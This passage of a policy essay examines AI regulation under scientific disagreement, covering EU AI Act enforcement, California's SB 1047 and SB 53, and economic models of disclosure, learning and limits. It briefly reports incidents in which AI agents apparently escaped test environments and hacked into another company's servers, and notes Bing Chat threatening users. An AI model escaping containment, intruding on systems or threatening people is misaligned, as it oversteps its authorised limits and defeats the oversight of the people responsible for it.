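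Article 93 allows the Commission to require a company to comply, to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can avoid a longer dispute by offering its own safeguards, which the Commission can then make legally binding. Under Article 101, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while the maximum in California is $1 million per violation. The Commission can fine a company for refusing to answer a request or blocking an evaluation, even if the model turns out to be safe.

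But the company can keep selling its model until the Commission acts, which may take a long time. The Next Web reported that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, when the Commission could not yet compel it. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). That is a substantial team for a regulator in this field, but they have to check several companies that each release new models every few months.

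Enforcement also draws political criticism. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different digital law. Before August, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind that appeal, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years".

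### The first requests for information

The AI Office made its first requests within a month of gaining these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, 2026, while Mondaq gives August 29. The earlier date is more likely for at least some of the requests, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and dealt with the AI Office directly, and August 29 was a Saturday.

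One set concerned safety and went to developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the scientific panel on October 9 that it covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The other set covered training data and copyright. Virkkunen put the number of companies at about 10 for safety and about 20 for copyright, according to *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24. Mondaq gives more than 30 for copyright alone.

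Although the AI Office gave the documents the heading "Simple request for information", Mondaq describes them as legally binding for model providers. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. According to Mondaq, companies may decline to answer a "simple" request when it concerns AI systems, the products built on models.

Not every leading developer received a request. Virkkunen said the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). She also told TVN24 that the AI Office had sent guidelines on how companies should arrange external evaluations. If companies follow the guidelines, their test results should be easier to compare.

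OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Officials said both companies had briefed the Commission about their hacking incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

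### Whether the Act reaches models under test

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 14, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Lawyers argue that it doesn't. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

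A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* read the exclusion more narrowly. The official said that the Commission will not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official believed had happened with Hugging Face.

For a model that has never gone on sale, the companies' reading seems to fit the Act's wording better, though the Commission's has some support. Article 2(8) does not exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the Act, and an agent inside another company's servers is plainly in the real world. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, and one of the Act's introductory recitals refers to serious incidents that development causes. But the Act defines real-world testing as planned testing of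 a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an escape. Placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially in the EU, which does not happen when an agent breaks into an American company.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers only activity before release, so it is much weaker for a model that Europeans can already buy. A company that lost control of such a model while testing it could not easily claim that the Act does not yet apply. The AI Office can also ask how a company secures, evaluates and monitors the models it already sells without first deciding whether the Act covers unreleased ones.

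The Act may not cover all internal use of models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider can place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. The usual exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. However, a company's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if that use is "in the Union". A company that runs an unreleased model only on its own premises in San Francisco may therefore have no duties under the Act, even though California requires large developers to report on such use.

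The dispute affects the evidence that matters most for disagreements about loss of control. If the companies are right, the AI Office will have to rely on what they volunteer about failures during testing of unreleased models. Even if the Commission is right, its authority begins only after a model has escaped, too late for the evaluation and mitigation that might have prevented the escape.

The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records that the Commission had already called a special meeting of the panel on October 9 to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Bengio is a member of the panel, which can issue alerts that lead to a formal evaluation. According to Mätzler's account of December 2, the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Public accounts up to that date describe no formal evaluation,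 restriction or fine. If the Commission fines a company over a model under test, the company can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to decide whether the Act applied.

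## Whether expert disagreement explains the turn to disclosure

European legislators faced the same disagreement among scientists as California's legislators, but still gave a regulator the power to take a model off the market. Expert disagreement therefore does not force a government to limit itself to requiring disclosure, though it may explain why California did. Documents from 2024 and 2025 show the reasons officials gave and the order of events, but they are weaker evidence of motive, because a governor who vetoes a bill chooses which of his reasons to publish.

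### What Newsom asked for when he vetoed SB 1047

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Like the first version of New York's RAISE Act, the bill also set a substantive limit by barring the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li criticised it. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* describes heavy opposition across the technology industry.

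In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computation could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's rules did not depend on whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI systems and their capabilities are developing. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he called for safety protocols, proactive guardrails and severe consequences for bad actors.

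Newsom described a dispute over whether cost and computing power should determine which models the state regulates. He did not mention that scientists disagree about how dangerous AI is, and he did not ask for disclosure in place of limits. Other opponents of the bill did cite a lack of evidence. In an open letter to Newsom, quoted by Casper and colleagues, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress argued that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models.

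SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, does not fix the fault he emphasised. It also has a computing threshold, and it reserves most of its demanding duties for companies with large revenues. The two decisions may be consistent, since a badly drawn threshold does less damage in a lighter law, but then the burden on companies mattered more to him than his veto message suggests. The blogger thezvi noted in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that the vetoed bill mainly required companies to create, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing, which is hard to reconcile with Newsom's demand for safety protocols in the message. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, complained in a California State Senate press release that Newsom had faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough. Both men wanted the bill to pass, but the text of the message supports these criticisms.

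A statement that 17 academics published five days before the veto provides a stronger link between expert disagreement and Newsom's decision. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) cited the debate over SB 1047 as a sign that researchers disagreed about which risks to prioritise, whether and when they would materialise, and who should deal with them. It concluded that "highly committal" policy should therefore meet a high standard of evidence. Li was one of the 17, and when Newsom announced the veto, he named her among the researchers who would help him with the trajectory analysis (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). At least one person whose advice he sought had therefore made the argument from disagreement, but whether it persuaded him is unknown.

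### How the California Report moved from uncertainty to transparency

Newsom's request led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Five of the 17 academics had leading roles in it: Li was a co-lead, Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer, and three others were senior advisers. A report by supporters of SB 1047 might have reached different conclusions. But the draft's reviewers included both Bengio and Narayanan, who disagree about much else.

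In the report, Bommasani and colleagues attribute the experts' disagreement to partial evidence. They then say that the inconclusive evidence "motivates" their interest in public transparency, access for outside researchers and incident reporting. On this reasoning, thin evidence explains both why experts disagree and why the state should gather more, so the disagreement is only indirectly a reason for disclosure. The case for disclosure would have been just as strong if every expert had guessed a 1% chance of catastrophe from the same thin evidence.

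Several of their arguments for transparency do not depend on uncertainty about catastrophe. Governments buy AI systems and need information about them. Companies that must publish their safety practices may compete to improve them. Much of the information already exists inside the companies, so sharing it should cost little.

The report's historical evidence also supports measures other than disclosure. The report cites the Stern Review, a study commissioned by the British government, which put the cost of reducing greenhouse gas emissions at about 1% of global GDP a year and the long-term cost of inaction at 5% or more. It concludes from this example that projections can justify early action despite uncertainty. Its examples of successful policy include building codes and compulsory seat belts, which are substantive standards. The report does not argue for or against any particular bill,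 so it left legislators free to go further than disclosure.

### From the report to SB 53, and a different choice in Britain

Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025 as a narrower bill, mainly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, about three weeks after the governor's working group published its final report, he added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and said the expanded bill was based on the group's recommendations. The findings at the start of SB 53 repeat several of the report's principles almost word for word, including the claim that transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. The stated reason for disclosure is that there are gaps in what the government and the public know, and the findings contain no mention of disagreement among experts.

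This is good evidence that the report shaped the contents of SB 53, but much weaker evidence that it persuaded legislators that a limit would be a mistake. The same legislature had passed SB 1047 a year earlier, and Wiener now needed a bill that Newsom would sign. Basing it on a report Newsom had commissioned was an obvious choice, whatever Wiener thought of the report's reasoning.

SB 53 also departs from the report in places. Bommasani and colleagues warned against generic thresholds based on company size, but the law uses a revenue threshold. They also recommended a safe harbor for independent researchers who test models, which the law does not provide.

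Britain's government gave a similar reason for waiting but made a different choice. In its February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation, it said that every country would eventually need to legislate once understanding of the risks had matured. Until then, Britain would rely on existing regulators, voluntary cooperation from companies and its own testing institute. A year later, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions on 15 evidence-seeking measures and credited Britain with only one, the institute. The European Union had nine in full and five in part. A government can therefore cite immature understanding as a reason to postpone disclosure duties as well as limits.

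### How much evidence a law should need

In 2024, Bommasani and 16 other academics called for more transparency, but they also wanted more research before governments settled the details. They found "no solid evidence" behind the computing thresholds in American and European policy, and called for more rigorous study of which developers to cover. They also wanted to know how much disclosure would be useful without overburdening companies. A government that followed this advice strictly might have delayed even a reporting requirement.

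Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that requiring a high standard of proof can prevent people from getting the information needed to meet it. They argued that the existing evidence is both limited and biased, partly because companies decide what to reveal. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind it, so other researchers could not learn from them. Evidence also tends to be biased towards harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record had encouraged engineers to neglect warnings.

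The 15 measures would produce evidence without anyone first having to decide which risks are real. Governments would set up institutes to study AI. Developers would register their most advanced models, including those they never release, and document their risk assessments, security and use of computing power. They would also have independent assessors examine the models, and would report on the models' effects after release. The public could read redacted versions of the documents that authorities would see in full.

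One of the measures would let courts compare a defendant's documentation with its competitors'. A company would be in a weak position in a lawsuit if its records showed that it had ignored a danger its rivals had addressed, which would give it a reason to act. Disclosure could therefore change how companies behave even without a statutory limit, provided that someone can sue.

Casper and colleagues also answered two likely objections from industry. The first was that the duties would be burdensome, and they replied that leading developers had already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. The second was that disclosure would lead to stricter rules. They replied that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, as evidence is meant to do. This reply is reasonable, but it shows why a company might oppose a reporting duty that costs almost nothing to meet.

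The other side moved towards them in July 2025, when all 17 academics and the remaining leaders of the California Report published a revised argument in the journal *Science*. They no longer asked that committal policy meet a high standard of evidence. They acknowledged that opponents of regulation had sometimes used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and recommended that governments require major companies to disclose more about their safety practices. They also wanted governments to help researchers form a scientific consensus, but expected this to be difficult because of "striking divides" in the field, according to *Top scholars call for evidence based approach to AI policy*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

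By the time Newsom signed SB 53, both sides of this argument supported mandatory disclosure, though they still differed in emphasis about limits. The *Science* paper argued that evidence should determine where government intervenes, with particular attention to marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. Casper and colleagues did not treat thin evidence as a decisive reason to wait.

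### What opponents can both accept

Disagreement could also have led to disclosure through bargaining. People who disagree about the danger may support disclosure for different reasons. Someone who expects a catastrophe wants early warning, while someone who doubts it expects the facts to show that some rules are premature. On this account, disclosure passes because it is the option left after each side rejects the other's preferred policy, even if nobody believes that uncertainty makes it the best one.

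About two weeks after the veto, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published a joint proposal that fits this account well. Ball, a policy analyst, had opposed SB 1047, while Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI because he doubted it would act responsibly, had supported it. They proposed that companies tell the public when models still in development reach major new capabilities, publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, and publish their arguments that the models are safe. They also wanted whistleblowers protected. SB 53 later included versions of some of these ideas, although it has companies send information about internal models to a state office rather than to the public.

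In 2025, a broader group than Ball and Kokotajlo found similar common ground. Kokotajlo and co-authors from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years, wrote an essay with Narayanan and Kapoor, whose *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that the effects will take decades to spread. They agreed that transparency, auditing and incident reporting are beneficial, and that governments need the capacity to follow what the industry is doing. The essay appeared after Newsom had signed SB 53, so it cannot have influenced the law.

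However, the two camps agreed on more than the laws require. The essay also records agreement that AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems, which is closer to a limit on use than to disclosure. In 2024, the 17 academics had called for a blueprint matching possible conditions, such as a specific dangerous capability, to policy responses. Transformer's *What would evidence based AI policy* pointed out that this resembled an if-then commitment, and recommended such commitments as "worldview-agnostic", because people can agree on what to do if a capability arrives without agreeing on whether it will. If legislators had enacted everything both camps accepted, SB 53 might have included independent audits and perhaps a limit triggered by a stated capability. It has neither, so something besides disagreement must have narrowed the law.

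### What the rival explanations predict

Four other explanations make predictions that can be compared with the record.

| Explanation | What it predicts that disagreement alone does not |
|---|---|
| Industry lobbying | Officials drop what companies most oppose, even where experts on both sides support it |
| Threatened federal preemption (a national law or order that overrides state law) | States narrow their bills after the threat appears, and make room for a federal standard |
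| Weak state capacity | States avoid duties that need expert officials, and better-staffed regulators take on more |
| Constitutional limits | States ask for facts and for companies' own documents, and avoid compelling contested statements |

Lobbying best explains what the laws left out. Legislatures in California and New York each passed a ban on unreasonably risky models while scientists were divided, and in each state the governor stopped it. The scientific dispute was much the same before and after the governors stepped in, so it cannot explain the reversals by itself. New York also removed independent audits, which experts in both camps had endorsed. On the day of the California veto, the state's Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom and said that SB 1047 would have put California's position as a global hub of innovation at "tremendous risk" (CalChamber 2024). Newsom had opened his veto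 message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

But a shared argument does not prove that lobbyists supplied it, since any governor of California has reason to care about the industry. Companies were also divided. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. And Illinois enacted the audits that New York had removed, so lobbying did not produce the same result everywhere.

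Lobbying is also hard to separate from disagreement, because an industry can exaggerate a scientific dispute to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues compare some calls for evidence about AI to the campaigns of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies. Transformer suspected that people want to prevent any regulation if they demand evidence but refuse to say what evidence would change their minds. Whether someone will name that evidence is a fair test of their sincerity. The 17 academics had at least proposed to write down in advance which conditions should trigger which responses.

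Most plausibly, disagreement among experts made disclosure easier to pass, while industry opposition and the governors' concern for the industry helped keep stricter provisions out. The public record supports the first claim better than the second, because the proposals were published but the negotiations were private. Newsom changed his position in 2026 while scientists remained divided, which is another reason to doubt that their disagreement had determined his choice.

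Federal preemption cannot explain the veto. State AI laws faced no serious federal threat in September 2024, and Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. The threat came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, and Wiener expanded SB 53 about a week later. He may have waited for the threat to recede, but he was also waiting for the working group's report. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and that month Governor Hochul agreed to sign a narrower RAISE Act. Illinois then passed a stricter law than California's or New York's. Preemption probably better explains why all three laws allow for a federal standard than why they rely on disclosure.

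Weak state capacity fits more of the pattern. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee development, while SB 53 gave most of the work to an existing emergency office. Some commenters on the draft of the California Report doubted that the state had the technical expertise to regulate AI, and a few thought meaningful oversight might be impossible. The European Union, which assigned the subject to an office with 140 staff, also took on the harder task of judging whether companies have reduced their risks. Illinois made up for the shortage of state expertise by having developers hire private auditors. Britain is the exception, because it built one of the best-known public testing institutes and still imposed no reporting duties on developers. A government may need capacity to make a limit work, but having that capacity evidently does not lead it to adopt one.

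Constitutional limits explain the form of the disclosure duties better than they explain why legislatures prefer disclosure. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech, so it is an obstacle to disclosure laws in particular. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold a mandate if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not excessive. A law that made every developer warn customers of a risk of human extinction would be hard to defend under that standard while LeCun and Bengio disagree about whether the risk exists. SB 53 avoids the problem by having each company publish its own framework and assessments. Expert disagreement therefore gives a legislature a legal reason to let companies describe the risk in their own words.

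## What theory says about learning before limiting

Gathering evidence before setting a limit helps only if the evidence could change what legislators do next. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the 1970s, mostly for pollution and wild land, and a few have recently applied the same methods to AI.

### What a finding is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from making a decision after learning something instead of before:

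V = E{max E(U | s)} − max E(U)

U is the payoff from an action, s is a finding that may arrive, and "max" means choosing the action with the highest expected payoff. The first term is the expected payoff averaged over all possible findings, assuming the decision-maker responds to each in the best way. The second term is the highest expected payoff from deciding now. V is never negative for someone who can ignore the finding, and it is zero if no possible finding would change their choice.

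Suppose a severe harm would cost society 100 units and a limit costing 5 units would prevent it. Someone who weighs costs against expected losses should impose the limit if the probability of harm is above 5%. A sceptic puts the probability at 1% and a pessimist at 20%. A safety test raises an alarm half the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it isn't.

Without the test, the sceptic would impose no limit and expect to lose 1 unit. With it, she would impose the limit only after an alarm, which cuts her expected loss to about 0.77 units, so the test is worth about 0.23 units to her. The pessimist would impose the limit without waiting for the test. If the test raised no alarm, his estimate would fall only to about 12%, so he would still want the limit, and the test is worth nothing to him.

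People who disagree about a danger can therefore also disagree about whether to study it first. Casper and colleagues argued that a duty to gather evidence is more valuable when less is known, but this holds only if the evidence could be strong enough to change a decision. A better test, which caught a real danger 95% of the time, would be worth about 0.7 units to the sceptic and 2.9 to the pessimist, because finding no danger would now reassure the pessimist.

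The formula leaves out any harm that occurs during the wait. Suppose a perfect test takes a year. By the pessimist's estimate, waiting for it is a mistake if more than a fifth of the potential loss would occur in that year, while by the sceptic's it is a mistake only if nearly all of the loss would. The two could agree about how fast AI is advancing and still disagree about how long a government should study it before limiting it.

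### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

Waiting has an extra benefit when an action cannot be undone. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is the classic analysis, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. Suppose that cutting down a forest yields 10 units, and that in a year its owner will learn whether keeping it is worth 16 units or nothing, with equal probability. An owner who had to make a final choice now would cut it down, because keeping it has an expected value of 8. An owner who waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and cut it down otherwise, which yields 13 on average. Even if the delay reduces this by 1 unit, waiting is better than cutting now.

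The gain of 3 units, from 10 to 13, is the quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, describes it more precisely as the value of learning conditional on preservation, because the owner benefits from the new information only if the forest is still standing when it arrives.

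The argument applies most directly to AI when a company publishes a model's weights, because the company cannot recall the copies that others have made. If evidence about the model's dangers is likely to arrive soon, even a person who expects the model to be safe has some reason to wait before publishing the weights.

But a limit can be hard to undo as well. A company that abandons a line of research may lose the team working on it, and a rule gains defenders once some businesses profit from it. The environmental economist Charles Kolstad observed in 1996 that a society that invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low cannot instantly get its money back. Since irreversible harm is a reason to restrict early and irreversible regulation is a reason to wait, irreversibility alone does not settle when a government should restrict. It does favour measures that are easier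 to reverse, such as a release in stages or a limit that expires unless the legislature renews it. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, recommends that governments build the capacity to regulate now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI. That would make later action easier without committing them to a particular limit.

Economists have also asked whether expecting better science should make a society more cautious today. Larry Epstein proved in 1980 that this expectation strengthens the incentive to stay flexible, but his general condition often gives no clear answer for pollutants that accumulate. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) gives a clear answer for a simple case. It compares two societies that face the same risk from a possibly toxic product, only one of which expects to learn more about it.

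The better-informed society faces two opposing effects. It can "learn then act", consuming freely now because it can later match its precautions to the actual danger. But those precautions may require large, sudden sacrifices, and a society that dislikes that prospect will "act then learn", cutting its consumption early. Gollier and colleagues show that the second effect is stronger only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how much more they save when their future income becomes less certain.

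In the common family of utility functions with constant relative risk aversion γ, the condition depends only on γ. At consumption c, absolute risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion when γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. The prospect of better science justifies more prevention today at γ = 0.5 and less at γ = 2. Gollier and colleagues found that this holds with or without a constraint that makes past consumption irreversible. A legislator therefore cannot infer from "we will know more in five years" whether to wait or act now.

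### How two experts can agree on a limit while moving further apart

Suppose the sceptic and the pessimist see new evidence and agree on how much more likely it is if the danger is real than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by that ratio. The sceptic's 1% is odds of 1 to 99. A finding ten times more likely if the danger is real changes those odds to 10 to 99, or about 9%. The pessimist's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, which become 10 to 4, or about 71%.

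| Finding | Sceptic | Pessimist | Gap in percentage points | Limit worthwhile above 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1% | 20% | 19 | They disagree |
| 3 times likelier if the danger is real | 3% | 43% | 40 | They disagree |
| 10 times likelier if the danger is real | 9% | 71% | 62 | Both say yes |
| 10 times likelier if there is no danger | 0.1% | 2.4% | 2.3 | Both say no |

After the strong alarming finding, the two experts support the same limit, even though the gap between their estimates has more than tripled. The ratio of their odds is still about 25 to 1. The weaker finding also makes both experts think AI is more likely to be dangerous, but it changes neither one's view of the limit. A survey that tracked only the gap between experts' estimates would show that neither finding reduced disagreement, and would miss the agreement on policy that the strong finding produced.

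The strength of evidence needed can be worked out beforehand. To move the sceptic from 1% to 5%, a finding has to be at least 5.2 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. To bring the pessimist down to 5%, a finding has to be 4.75 times as likely if there is no danger. A limit that cost 2 units instead of 5 would need weaker evidence. It would be worthwhile above a 2% probability of danger, so the finding that was only three times as likely if the danger is real would be enough to persuade the sceptic.

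### When shared evidence does not bring beliefs together

The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that people who reason correctly from the same informative evidence will eventually agree, however far apart they start, unless one of them ruled out the truth from the beginning. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) showed that this depends on people knowing how the evidence relates to the truth. In practice, experts often disagree about what a finding means.

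In their model, two people watch the same endless series of signals but are slightly unsure how often each signal would appear if a given theory were true. They come to agree on how often the signals occur but may still disagree about which theory explains them. For any standard model of learning, the economists could construct a vanishingly small uncertainty of this kind that leaves both people almost sure their beliefs will continue to differ significantly. One of their examples is a search for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but if inspectors found it everywhere in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments.

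The result depends on the mathematical form of the uncertainty, and disagreement disappears if people treat extreme surprises as sufficiently improbable. When the uncertainty is small, beliefs also come close together for long periods before they separate again. Governments have limited evidence, so that middle period may be the one that matters to them.

The same thing can happen with a safety test. Suppose the sceptic thinks there is a 90% chance that the test described earlier is broken and raises an alarm half the time on any model, safe or dangerous. The pessimist is sure that it works. After two independent alarms, the pessimist's estimate rises from 20% to 96%, while the sceptic's rises from 1% to 1.1%. Further alarms, however many, will barely raise her estimate, because each one makes her more confident that the test is broken.

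Evidence about the test itself would do more to persuade her. Suppose the developer first runs the test ten times on models that both experts accept as harmless, and it never raises an alarm. Her confidence that the test works rises from 10% to about 99%. A single alarm on the disputed model then raises her estimate of the danger to about 8%, which is enough for her to support the limit. A mandate that made companies publish their tests' error rates could therefore resolve more disagreement than one that made them publish more results.

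Even a test that everyone trusts will not settle a dispute if the rival theories predict the same result. One expert may think people will always be able to control AI systems, while another thinks they will lose control once systems become far more capable than today's. Both may expect the next few generations of models to pass most safety tests and fail some in minor ways. If so, those results are equally likely under both theories and should change neither expert's mind. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that agreeing about future observations is different from agreeing about the underlying state of the world, and these two experts could make identical forecasts of next year's transparency reports while still disagreeing about control.

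To get past this problem, experts need to find an observation that can be made sooner and about which their theories predict different things, and to name it before anyone knows the result. If they cannot, even complete reports on current models will not bring them to agreement, and a government will have to decide while they still disagree.

### Why a duty to report can discourage testing

All of this assumes that someone has done the tests. Whether a company tests depends partly on what it would have to do if the result were bad.

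Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 why companies might disclose what they know without any legal duty. Suppose buyers know that products range from harmless to very dangerous and that each company knows where its own falls. If buyers assume that a silent company's product is average, companies with safer products will say so. Buyers will then assume that the remaining silent companies' products are worse than average, which gives the safest of those companies a reason to disclose too. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by disclosing.

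Unravelling fails if silence has an innocent explanation. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point out that a silent company may simply never have tested its product, so buyers cannot treat silence as proof of danger. A further problem with AI is that many of the feared harms would fall on bystanders. A business buying a model to help with its accounts has little reason to pay less because the model might also help someone build a weapon.

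A duty to disclose is a remedy when companies already have the information, but Polinsky and Shavell show that it also makes testing less attractive. Suppose a company earns 12 units if a test shows that its product is safe and 2 if the test shows that it is dangerous, and the company thinks both results equally likely. With mandatory disclosure, buyers take silence to mean that the company did not test, so a silent company earns 6. Testing yields 7 on average, a gain of only 1. With voluntary disclosure, buyers allow for the chance that a silent company is hiding a bad result, so it earns 5. A company that tests can publish a good result and hide a bad one, which yields 8.5 on average, a gain of 3.5. If the test costs 2 units, the company will run it only when disclosure is voluntary.

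Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, information benefits society by leading more people to buy a product that is safer than they expected and fewer to buy one that is more dangerous. Under voluntary disclosure, the public gets more of the good news but firms withhold the bad, so voluntary disclosure is preferable only if the extra good news is worth more than the missing warnings. That seems unlikely for catastrophic risks, where a government needs the warnings most.

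A duty to disclose can discourage testing even when testing is free, a case Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite studied in 1985. If companies must disclose whatever they learn, a company with no results can truthfully say it did not test, and buyers will treat its product as average. Without the duty, buyers would be suspicious of a company that kept quiet when it could have tested for free, which would push it to test and publish.

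The remedy is to require companies to run tests as well as report the results. Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would not have this drawback if a government could perfectly control which tests companies ran, but regulators seldom know enough to do that. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a rider weighing 150 pounds but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test resistance to fire but not whether the smoke is poisonous. A company can follow such rules and still avoid learning about the dangers the rules leave out.

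SB 53 is vulnerable to this problem because developers choose their own tests, and a company that plans few tests will have few results to summarise. The EU AI Act comes closer to a duty to test because it requires state-of-the-art evaluation. Its general wording may also stay useful longer than a list of tests would, though it leaves companies and the AI Office to argue over what counts as state of the art.

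Liability can also change the incentive. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers then have no reason to care about the risk, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary. Companies in the model account for what they learn when they set their prices. But this requires that the company can pay, and if a disaster cost more than the company owned, other people would bear the rest of the loss.

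### Economic models of regulating AI

The first detailed models of AI regulation under uncertainty reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about how people learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that grows faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. If a disaster occurs, some industries cannot switch back to the old one. Society learns simply by waiting, since each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, and faster once people are fairly sure that it is safe.

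In their numerical example, the initial probability that the technology will prove disastrous is 20%, and any disaster takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Half of the industries using the technology when disaster strikes cannot go back to the old one, and the damage is between one and five times what they produce. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

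In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, for two reasons. They assume that damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities, so faster growth means a worse disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a short delay loses little by comparison. The result reverses if the damage is small enough that the technology is worth using even after a disaster.

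At the rate in this example, waiting would settle an argument very slowly. After 20 uneventful years, someone who began at 20% would still put the probability of disaster at about 8%, and they would need 31 years in total to fall below 5%. This is the strongest reason in the model to look for faster ways to learn, but the model doesn't include any. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however widely it uses the technology, though they acknowledge that early adoption might teach people how to use it safely. The economist Joshua Gans has modelled that possibility. According to Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, his work shows that learning through use can justify faster adoption if the adoption is reversible. Gans also finds that liability after the fact often works better than restrictions in advance.

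In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to temporarily bar the technology from the industries where it could do the most harm and let the others choose freely. This is a substantive limit that applies while the evidence accumulates. However, the model concerns the use of a technology across the economy, so it is more relevant to AI in schools or power grids than to whether a company should train a more capable AI system.

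The model that fits this subject most closely is by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not been through peer review. It includes both uncertainty about harm and disagreement between developers and the rest of society, and it assumes that developers are the optimists. A developer can release a model to everyone or try it first on a limited number of users, which may reveal how harmful it is. The case for a trial depends on this ratio:

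Λ = β/(1 − β) × E(max{b − h, 0}) ÷ (h₀ − b)

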